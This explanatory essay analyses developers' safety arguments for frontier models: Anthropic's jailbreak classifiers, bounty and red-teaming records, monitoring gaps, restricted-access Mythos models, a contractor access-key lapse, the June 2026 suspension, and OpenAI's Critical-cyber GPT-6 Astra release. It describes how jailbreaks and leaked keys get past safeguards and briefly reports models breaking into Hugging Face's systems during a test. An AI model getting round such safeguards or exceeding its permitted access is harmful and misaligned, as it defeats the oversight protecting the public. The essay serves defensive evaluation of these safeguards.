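The new claim needs much the same premises as the old one. The test requests have to cover the attackers' routes to harm, the red-teamers have to try as hard as real attackers would, and the model has to behave in tests as it does in use. Later methods also must not make the attack much easier. The last premise may be the least secure, because attackers can use AI too. OpenAI already uses automated attackers to test its own models, and other people can build similar tools.

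The number of attackers makes the claim harder to support. Suppose 200 red-teamers, chosen at random from everyone who might try, all fail. A developer could then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of such people would succeed. If 10,000 people tried after the release, nearly 150 could still succeed, and a single person who published a universal jailbreak would let everyone else bypass the safeguards.

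Defenders of safeguards can reply that a developer can repair a safeguard, but can't keep arguing that its model lacks a dangerous ability after discovering that it has one. A developer that discovers a jailbreak can block the method and test again. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes retesting the model against jailbreaks that testers had found in earlier periods. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

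This is a good reply, and it changes what the developer has to prove. It no longer has to show that nobody can defeat its safeguards, which would be hopeless given the Institute's record of finding a universal jailbreak in every system. It has to show that

time to notice + time to repair < time an attacker needs to finish.

There is reasonable evidence that developers can repair a known fault quickly, but much less that they would notice one in time. SecureBio reported its finding, and someone hoping for a reward from a scheme such as Anthropic's bug bounty might do the same, but an attacker would keep quiet. Even well-meaning researchers may not come forward because, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, they have no safe and reliable way to tell companies what they have found. Developers also can't take back answers that the model gave before the repair.

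Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response to a new jailbreak before releasing a model. A company could go further and test how quickly it notices jailbreaks. It could ask a few red-teamers to secretly use a working jailbreak on the live system, with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous questions, and record how many days its monitoring takes to catch them.

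## Anthropic's argument that its biological safeguards are sufficient

In February 2026, Anthropic published the kind of argument for real models that Clymer and colleagues had written for an imaginary one. It accepted that Claude Opus 4.6 might be able to significantly help people with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but argued that its safeguards kept the danger small. For weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, it still relied on an inability argument. Anthropic concentrated on pathogens that could start a pandemic, because it thought that attackers would need many separate chemical attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to catch them along the way.

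Written out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. To make a biological weapon, a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers from a model over weeks or months.
2. The jailbreaks that matter most are therefore those that work across the whole field and leave the model's abilities intact.
3. Attackers can rarely get hold of such a jailbreak.
4. When one appears, Anthropic finds it and repairs the weakness before anyone gets sustained help.
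5. The other ways of getting sustained help are less likely still.

Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low but not negligible". It applied this rating to both the marginal risk, which is what its models add to the danger from other developers' models, and the absolute risk, which is the total danger if every developer had similar models and practices.

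Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer had to compare a number with a limit, but Anthropic gave only a verbal rating, and thezvi complains that such ratings have no strict definition. Someone could reasonably call the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 very low whether it was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so the expected loss from a similar pandemic would be $1.6 billion a year at the higher chance and $16 million at the lower.

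### The classifiers and the search for ways past them

The argument relies heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that anyone can easily find universal jailbreaks that defeat refusal training in most AI models, so without classifiers its claim that jailbreaks are rare would be false. Anthropic has repeatedly changed these real-time classifiers to make them harder to defeat and cheaper to run. It also regularly sends identical test prompts to its own service and to the Amazon and Google services that offer Claude, to check that all three block the same content. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* concedes that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

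Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways past its classifiers. Approved testers on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a model. They try to make it answer eight harmful biology questions, and an automated grader judges how informative the answers are. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for a less general one. From May 2025 to February 2026, an average of more than 100 people a month took part. Anthropic can train on their attempts, so even a failed attack may help improve the classifiers.

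The size of the reward matters because a tester could sell a jailbreak to someone else. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000, so a tester who only wanted money would do better to report the jailbreak to Anthropic for the $45,000 reward. The tester could instead sell it to ten people for $5,000 each, but then any of the ten could try to claim the reward. Anthropic similarly argues that a black-market seller would need customers who all kept the secret, one of whom would have to be the attacker.

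Anthropic also hires firms to search criminal forums and other hidden parts of the internet. The firms look for universal jailbreaks, markets that sell them, and leaked access keys, especially keys from customers whom Anthropic has exempted from the classifiers. As of February 2026, Anthropic was not aware of any public universal jailbreak since May 2025, and the firms had found none in private spaces. But bounty participants and outside red teams had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

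### How often a jailbreak would be available

Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. "Publicly known" means people could easily find it by searching the internet for a word like "jailbreak". Anthropic expected these jailbreaks to make the model at least somewhat less capable. It also thought it would very likely notice if they became far more common than predicted, and could then consider more costly measures.

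One day in five to ten is 37 to 73 days a year, which is a lot of access. Its value to an attacker depends on how the days fall. The share of days with a working jailbreak depends on how often a new one appears and how long each one lasts, so very different patterns can give the same share:

| A new public jailbreak appears (invented figures) | Each one works for | Share of days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 10 days | 1 day | 10% |
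| Every 50 days | 5 days | 10% |
| Every 500 days | 50 days | 10% |

If a novice needs help for weeks or months, the pattern in the last row is by far the most dangerous, because it allows seven weeks of uninterrupted help. Anthropic's argument therefore depends more on the longest gap in protection than on the average, and the length of a gap depends on how quickly the company makes repairs.

The absence of any public jailbreaks seen since May 2025 supports the prediction, but not a much stronger one. If public jailbreaks appeared at random about four times a year, the chance of seeing none in nine months would be about 5% (e^(−4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.05). The record is therefore good evidence that the rate was below about four a year. At that rate, jailbreaks would be available on 11% of days if each lasted ten days, and on 33% if each lasted 30 days.

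### Weak points that Anthropic acknowledges

Anthropic was slower than it had hoped to repair the weaknesses that testers found. It did not say how long the repairs took, but promised to return to the subject in its next Risk Report. The delays didn't immediately help attackers, since testers had agreed to keep their methods secret. Anthropic also thinks that many jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, which it finds reassuring because repairing one weakness may block several methods, including some that nobody has reported. But the overlap also makes it more likely that an attacker will discover a weakness that testers have already found, so the testers' secrecy gives only limited protection until Anthropic repairs that weakness.

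Anthropic had also cut back on one way of detecting attacks. Its May 2025 safeguards plan included what it described as more powerful offline classifiers, which search for jailbreaks after a conversation. They can outperform real-time classifiers because they have more time and computing power. By February, Anthropic was emphasizing them less because it had not found them "actionable enough to prioritize". It gave no details, but the classifiers may have raised too many false alarms or found too little.

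The loss matters because offline monitoring is one of the few measures that might catch an attacker who has found a jailbreak and told nobody. Anthropic still investigates some misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and Anthropic lists offline monitoring among its cyber safeguards for Claude Fable 5, a later model. But offline monitoring gives little support to the February argument about biology.

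Searches of private forums don't fill the gap. Anthropic admits that when the firms find nothing, it is hard to tell whether no jailbreaks exist or the firms have failed to get into the places where people share them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firms would find a jailbreak on sale in such a place only 20% of the time. Finding nothing would then be 80% likely if one was on sale and certain if none was, a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1. Someone who started at 50% would still put the chance of a hidden jailbreak at 44%. The search for public jailbreaks is much better evidence, since a jailbreak counts as public only if it is easy to find.

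Anthropic also reported that most of the jailbreaks it knew of seemed to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially, though it had done only limited testing. This protection will weaken as models improve. In the 2025 planning trial, people with Opus 4 scored 63%. A jailbreak that cut that score by a third would have left them at 42%, the same as people using Sonnet 4, which Anthropic considered safe enough for its baseline protections. If a later model brought people to 90% (an invented figure), the same one-third cut would leave them at 60%, nearly the score of people using Opus 4 at full capability.

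### Other routes to sustained help

Anthropic lists seven other ways in which an attacker might get sustained help. It removed one from the published version and considers the other six less likely than the use of a public jailbreak:

| Route | Anthropic's reason for thinking it unlikely |
|---|---|
| Finding a universal jailbreak and keeping it secret | Extensive red-teaming finds only a few, and most make the model less capable |
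| Getting a secret jailbreak from someone else | All the buyers would have to keep it from Anthropic, and buying it could expose the attacker |
| Gaining or stealing an exemption from the classifiers | Anthropic vets exempt users, monitors their use and looks for leaked keys |
| Stealing the model's parameters | Most attackers could not get past Anthropic's security |
| Using a copy that someone else has stolen | The thief would have to make it widely available without Anthropic shutting it down |
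| Asking harmless-looking questions that add up to dangerous help | Anthropic designed the classifiers to limit this tactic |

Anthropic gives no probabilities, and several unlikely routes can add up to a substantial risk. If each of the seven routes independently had a 2% chance per year of giving some attacker sustained help, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 13%.

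Two failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 show that people can also get around the classifiers without a jailbreak. thezvi reports that a small number of contractors got an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, which let them talk to the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and thought the risk was low. The company had also left its biological classifiers off for some contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In February, Anthropic said it expected lapses in its classifiers to be rare, and that a lapse that let the model answer harmful requests would be worse than a period with a working universal jailbreak.

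### Whether one answer can be enough

Most of Anthropic's argument depends on the premise that attackers need weeks or months of help, because this premise lets Anthropic worry less about brief or narrow jailbreaks. A narrow, or non-universal, jailbreak works for only one or a few prompts, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). thezvi objects that an attacker may face only one or a few bottlenecks, and that a single conversation could help greatly with one of them.

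How much this matters depends on the attacker. Suppose that a project has ten steps and fails unless the person completes all of them. The numbers here are invented:

| Attacker | Effect of one good answer | Chance of success before | Chance of success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice with a 30% chance at every step | Raises one step to 90% | 6 in a million | 18 in a million |
| A skilled person with a 90% chance at nine steps and 1% at the tenth | Raises the tenth step to 50% | 0.4% | 19% |

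The answer triples the novice's chance of success, which remains tiny, but makes the skilled person 50 times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's premise is therefore plausible for the non-experts it describes. But the company considers its case strong enough to show that its models do not significantly raise the danger from individuals or small groups, and these include trained biologists who are stuck on one step. Although such biologists are much rarer than novices, each one is far more dangerous.

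Anthropic had anticipated part of this objection. It said it was unsure whether someone might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone, but it expected people with months to spend to benefit far more from continuing help. If that was wrong, Anthropic acknowledged, it would be less confident in its safeguards, though the classifiers would still be designed to block brief requests and many jailbreaks would still make the model less capable. According to thezvi, Anthropic added in August that models' poor strategic judgement makes a single conversation unlikely to help much. thezvi replies that the attacker may lack a specific piece of knowledge, not a strategy. That seems right for the skilled person in the example, who has already worked out the rest of the plan.

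The experiments with people give some support to both sides. Laboratory work often produces unexpected results, and people can deal with them better if they can keep asking questions. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices assembling DNA could not notice the models' mistakes, so a single wrong answer might have ruined their work. But in Anthropic's planning trial, people had at most two days with Opus 4, and their plans still scored 2.5 times as high as the control group's. Someone could get a written plan in a single session and keep it. All those plans contained critical failures, though a more capable model might produce fewer. Anthropic could test its premise directly with a trial that gives one group the model for an afternoon and another group the model throughout.

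### The argument after August 2026

In its August Risk Report, Anthropic rated the biological risk as low and retroactively raised February's rating from "very low" to "low", thezvi reports. By then it knew about the contractors' conversations, and its main worry was that it might have made other, similar mistakes. The February argument was poorly suited to catching such mistakes because it dealt at length with how people might defeat the classifiers but largely assumed that Anthropic had switched them on.

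The August report also weakened the case that jailbreaks are rare. thezvi concludes from it that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the Institute and its American counterpart had each tested several versions of the classifiers before Anthropic released Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had, for the first time, failed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's defences. On February 17, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

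The success of the Institute's experts shows that more than 100 bounty hunters a month can miss weaknesses that a better team finds. It doesn't refute the claim that attackers can rarely get a jailbreak, because a novice is very unlikely to match those experts. But an attacker with an automated tool for generating jailbreaks would need less skill.

Anthropic could use the overlap between different teams' discoveries to estimate how many jailbreaks nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the bounty found *a* jailbreaks, the Institute found *b*, and *c* were the same, the total would be about

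a × b / c.

If the bounty had found 6 jailbreaks and the Institute 10, with 2 in common (these figures are invented), the estimated total would be 30. The teams would have found 14 different jailbreaks between them, leaving about 16 undiscovered. The true total would probably be higher, because both teams are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks and so overlap more than they would by chance. Outsiders would still learn more from this rough estimate than from the number of people in the bounty.

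Anthropic plans to make its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the bounty's participants together, according to thezvi. If the UK AI Security Institute already does much better than those participants, that goal may be too modest. Anthropic also did without the Institute's help before at least one major release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the Institute.

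An outside review could test the argument as a whole, especially if the reviewers saw the parts Anthropic withheld from the public. According to thezvi, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, had the power to request a review of the August report but had not done so. SecureBio has the expertise to judge the biological evidence, but Anthropic had consulted it on the threat model and developed some of the virology tests with it, so reviewers who had no part in that work would be a valuable additional check.

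### Grading jailbreaks by severity

The distinction between universal and narrow jailbreaks proved hard to maintain in June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a jailbreak. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and still maintained that nobody had found a universal one against Claude Mythos (Willison, 2026). The government evidently thought that a narrow jailbreak could be serious enough to act on.

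After it made Fable 5 available again, Anthropic proposed a scale that developers and governments could use to discuss how serious a jailbreak is. The draft covers only cyberattacks. It runs from CJS-0, for a finding that is merely informational, to CJS-4, for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the level below. Reviewers add up scores for four qualities:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
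- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

Reviewers can raise the resulting level but can't lower it. They might raise it because a single output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. Anthropic thus accepts for cyberattacks much the same point that thezvi makes about biological weapons. If it applied the same rule to biology, a narrow jailbreak that solved one critical step could receive a high rating, and Anthropic would have to give such jailbreaks more weight in its February argument.

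Another part of the scale would transfer less well. A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other qualities. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but one that did so today would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can now detect the flaw.

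This makes sense for software, since defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it. But if several companies' models could give the same dangerous answer about a pathogen, a jailbreak that extracted it from Claude would add little risk, while the absolute risk would remain high. In February, Anthropic pointed out that robust defences are harder to build against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. A biological version of the scale would therefore need to rate how dangerous an answer is, as well as how much it adds to what other models already provide.

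## Claude Mythos and Claude Fable: limiting who may use the full capability

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. An attacker with the same model could have found and exploited the same flaws.

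Project Glasswing, the defensive programme, began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The terms restricted them to cybersecurity work. On June 2, Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

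As Anthropic said in the system card, its policy did not require it to withhold the model. The policy's four categories of catastrophic risk do not include cyberattacks. Anthropic said it would need better safeguards before releasing such a model to everyone, but it set no measurable standard for them. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell in advance when the restriction would end.

### One model under two names

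The restriction on access partly ended on June 9, when Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said at the launch that both were the same underlying model. On Fable 5, classifiers route requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and users are notified when this happens. Classifiers also route suspected distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers, to Opus 4.8. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8.

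Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5. It planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. This is a sensible precaution, since biologists don't need cyber capabilities for their work.

The switch to an older model makes a kind of inability argument possible again. If the classifiers catch a request, the user gets only the help that Opus 4.8 can give, and Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. As long as the classifiers keep catching such requests, the public gains little new ability to attack computers.

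Anthropic's confidence in those classifiers had apparently grown very quickly. A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built the safeguards that a general release would need. It may have meant safeguards that were both strong and precise. Fable 5's were strong, but Anthropic admitted that they blocked many harmless requests.

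Anthropic has kept the split in later versions. In October it opened a three-tier Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply, and moved the Glasswing partners into one of the tiers. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again the same underlying model, with Mythos available to vetted security teams and life scientists. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives these scores:

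| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known software flaws (CVE Rediscovery) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scores higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on all three tests when its safeguards are removed. Restricting Mythos therefore does little good unless the safeguards on the public models work.

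### Few, known and trustworthy

For Mythos itself, Anthropic accepts that the capability is present and argues that the people who hold it are few, known and trustworthy. To support this argument, a developer has to show that:

- its vetting keeps out people who would misuse the model
- nobody else can use a vetted person's credentials
- the group is small enough that rare failures stay rare
- nobody can copy the model.

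Anthropic's February 2026 figures on exemptions from its earlier models' biological classifiers give some idea of how small such a group is likely to be. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. Anthropic also offered Claude Gov, without required classifiers, on the US government's secret networks. It was willing to serve as many authorised users there as it had capacity for, and noted that millions of people hold the necessary clearances.

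Suppose that each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of misusing the model or losing their credentials to someone who would. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of users, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The value of *p* is invented, and so are the user numbers in the first and last rows:

| Group | Users | Chance of at least one failure per year | Chance per user that would keep the total to 1% |
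|---|---|---|---|
| Other exempt users | 300 | 3% | 1 in 30,000 |
| The life sciences company, at its limit | 10,000 | 63% | 1 in 1 million |
| Claude Gov, if a million people used it | 1,000,000 | Almost certain | 1 in 100 million |

A failure here would not be enough for an attack, because the person would still need the materials and skill to make a weapon. The groups also differ in ways not shown in the table. For example, someone who stole a Claude Gov password would still need to reach an isolated government network. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped exempting whole organisations and began exempting only the employees who could show a need, which should help at the life sciences company. Even so, no background check can show that a person has less than a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the model. It is fair to call several hundred people "few", but with 10,000 the developer has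 to rely mainly on catching misuse early.

Project Glasswing looks small because Anthropic counts organisations rather than individual users. If each of its roughly 200 partners gave the model to 50 employees (an invented figure), 10,000 people would have access.

Vetting also selects for skill. A security team or a virology laboratory qualifies because its members do advanced work, and these people could do the most harm if they chose to. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that an Army biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. Vetted users are much less likely than strangers to want to cause harm, but a skilled person who did want to might lack only one step, which a model could supply.

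Anthropic therefore also monitors how people use the models. In June it began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. Eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep no data can now keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2 until Anthropic finishes building a system that would monitor conversations inside a customer's own infrastructure. This means Anthropic may have no record to search afterwards for some users of Mythos 5.2, its strongest hacking model.

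Theft of a model's parameters is hardest to rule out when the attacker is a government. In February, Anthropic claimed that most attackers could not steal them, but it made an exception for sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. States are also among the most likely to want a model that excels at hacking. Because Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, the public version's safeguards would not stop someone who stole its parameters from using its full capability.

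Some evidence suggests that the restriction has kept attackers away. In the cyber cases in Anthropic's September threat report, the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. But Mythos was available to partners for less than five of the nine months that the cases cover, and the report can't include misuse that Anthropic missed.

### The exposed access key

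The clearest failure involved people outside the group Anthropic had chosen. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a few contractors had misused an access key, which they had got by exploiting a flaw. They worked for data-labelling companies, which produce and grade training material for AI models, and used the key to reach models unrelated to their assigned work. According to The Next Web, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview running without biological classifiers.

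Anthropic had said in the Mythos Preview system card that it would apply strong biological classifiers to the model and control any exemptions. Neither those controls nor careful vetting of Glasswing partners could stop someone who reached the model through a contractor's platform. A developer arguing that few people have access has to count everyone who can reach the model, including its own staff and suppliers.

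Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nearly all the delay therefore came from not noticing the problem, and slow detection was also the main weakness in developers' efforts to repair jailbreaks before attackers could use them. Without the tip, the contractors might have had access for much longer. Nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data. Two weeks of access is also less than the weeks or months of help that Anthropic thinks a novice would need, though it could be enough for a skilled person.

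On April 22, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported a similar case, in which members of an online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly, though not for cybersecurity. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at the recruiting and training company Mercor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. This may have been the incident that Anthropic disclosed in August, but the published accounts do not confirm it.

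### The suspension of June 2026

Three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government tried to restrict who could use the models by nationality. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on June 12 that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's account of the letter.

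The government ordered Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals, but the company suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign nationals from other users even for Mythos 5, whose users it had vetted. This suggests that it knew its partner organisations better than the individuals inside them, although the ban on its own foreign staff may also have made the model hard to operate.

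The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration also accused Anthropic of failing to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

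Access returned in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Available to everyone | Available to Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Suspended for everyone | Suspended for everyone |
| June 26 | Still suspended | Government permits access for listed organisations |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls | Government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access worldwide | Available to some US organisations, with talks continuing about the rest |

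The government thus let the version without cyber safeguards return before the version that had them. That makes sense only if it trusted the users on its list more than it trusted Fable 5's classifiers. The June 26 permission also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, so the government no longer treated nationality as decisive for them. Nationality is a poor test of trustworthiness. The original order would have excluded a foreign engineer who had helped build the model but let an American criminal use Fable 5.

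Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick had reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so partners could no longer rely on Anthropic's approval alone.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never gets the model's parameters or source code. The export rules that Lutnick relied on cover the release of technology, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service that they don't cover. The government could reply that users can copy some of a model's ability through distillation. This reply is unpersuasive, according to the essay, because the same rules exempt finished software from their restrictions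 on foreigners inside the country, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

### What the restriction buys and what it costs

Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its partners, about 200 in total, were at most 0.1% of that group. The rest still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but they can't use Mythos to search their own code. The June suspension also took the model away from defenders who had begun to depend on it.

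Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it is hard to tell dangerous work from ordinary research. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the block let Anthropic release the model for other uses. Most biologists therefore got answers from Opus 4.8, and Anthropic planned to admit only a small number of researchers to the biology programme at first.

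Limiting access gives defenders a head start, but its value depends on how fast they can repair the flaws they find. In the first two months of the project, partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic said the bottleneck had become checking, reporting and fixing them. If maintainers fixed 500 a month (an invented rate), more than 4,000 would remain after a year, even if nobody found any more. Admitting more organisations just to search for flaws might only add to the backlog. It would help more to admit maintainers who could use the model to write and test repairs to their own software.

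They may not have much time, because on June 2 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. Some rivals may also restrict access. OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. But Anthropic's vetting does not protect anyone from an equally capable model that a less careful company gives to everyone or publishes for download.

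## GPT-6 Astra: broad release of a model above the highest cyber threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. In April, Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public over similar abilities. OpenAI argued that it could release Astra broadly because safeguards would limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users.

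### What the policy required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches a threshold if it fits either of that threshold's two descriptions. The descriptions refer to zero-days (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about), exploits (working ways to attack through a flaw), and hardened targets (targets that their owners have strengthened against attack).

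| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
| Critical | Find zero-days and, with no person involved, build working exploits "of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal | Have sufficient safeguards during development too, and "halt further development" until it has specified what would meet a Critical standard |

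Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders assesses whether they do and makes a recommendation, and the company's top leadership decides. When the framework came out, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it generally did not specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and so committed the company to little. The objection matters more for Astra than for any earlier model because the whole case for releasing it depends on what counts as sufficient.

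OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It apparently did not, since in September 2026 it was still using the 2025 definition almost word for word. On August 18, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI therefore seems to have released its first Critical model under rules it already considered out of date.

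It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its framework's instruction to halt. It had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. When it found in August that Astra might be Critical, it paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI could argue that it complied because the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and it listed stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring on the day it announced the finding. But that reading would let a company end a halt just by listing safeguards. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, because its posts don't state the standard they had to meet.

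### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments. Help Net Security stressed in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that the conclusion was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. Twenty-five days after the announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

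The August statement meant only that an inability argument had failed. To show that the model had the dangerous capability, OpenAI needed to see the model use it. This is much easier in computer security than in biology, because a tester can let a model break into real software in a laboratory without harming anyone, whereas the equivalent biological test would be to make a weapon.

OpenAI's standard benchmark, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets toward a working exploit. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest level of reasoning effort, so the benchmark could not measure the upper limit of its ability. The score also partly reflected memory. In one task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw, and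 used that one to take control.

OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra ran its own code far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and exploited two zero-days that were not part of the test.

The most persuasive evidence came from attacks on real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, but no ideas about where to look. They then only supervised it for safety and checked its results. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating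 system to gain full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

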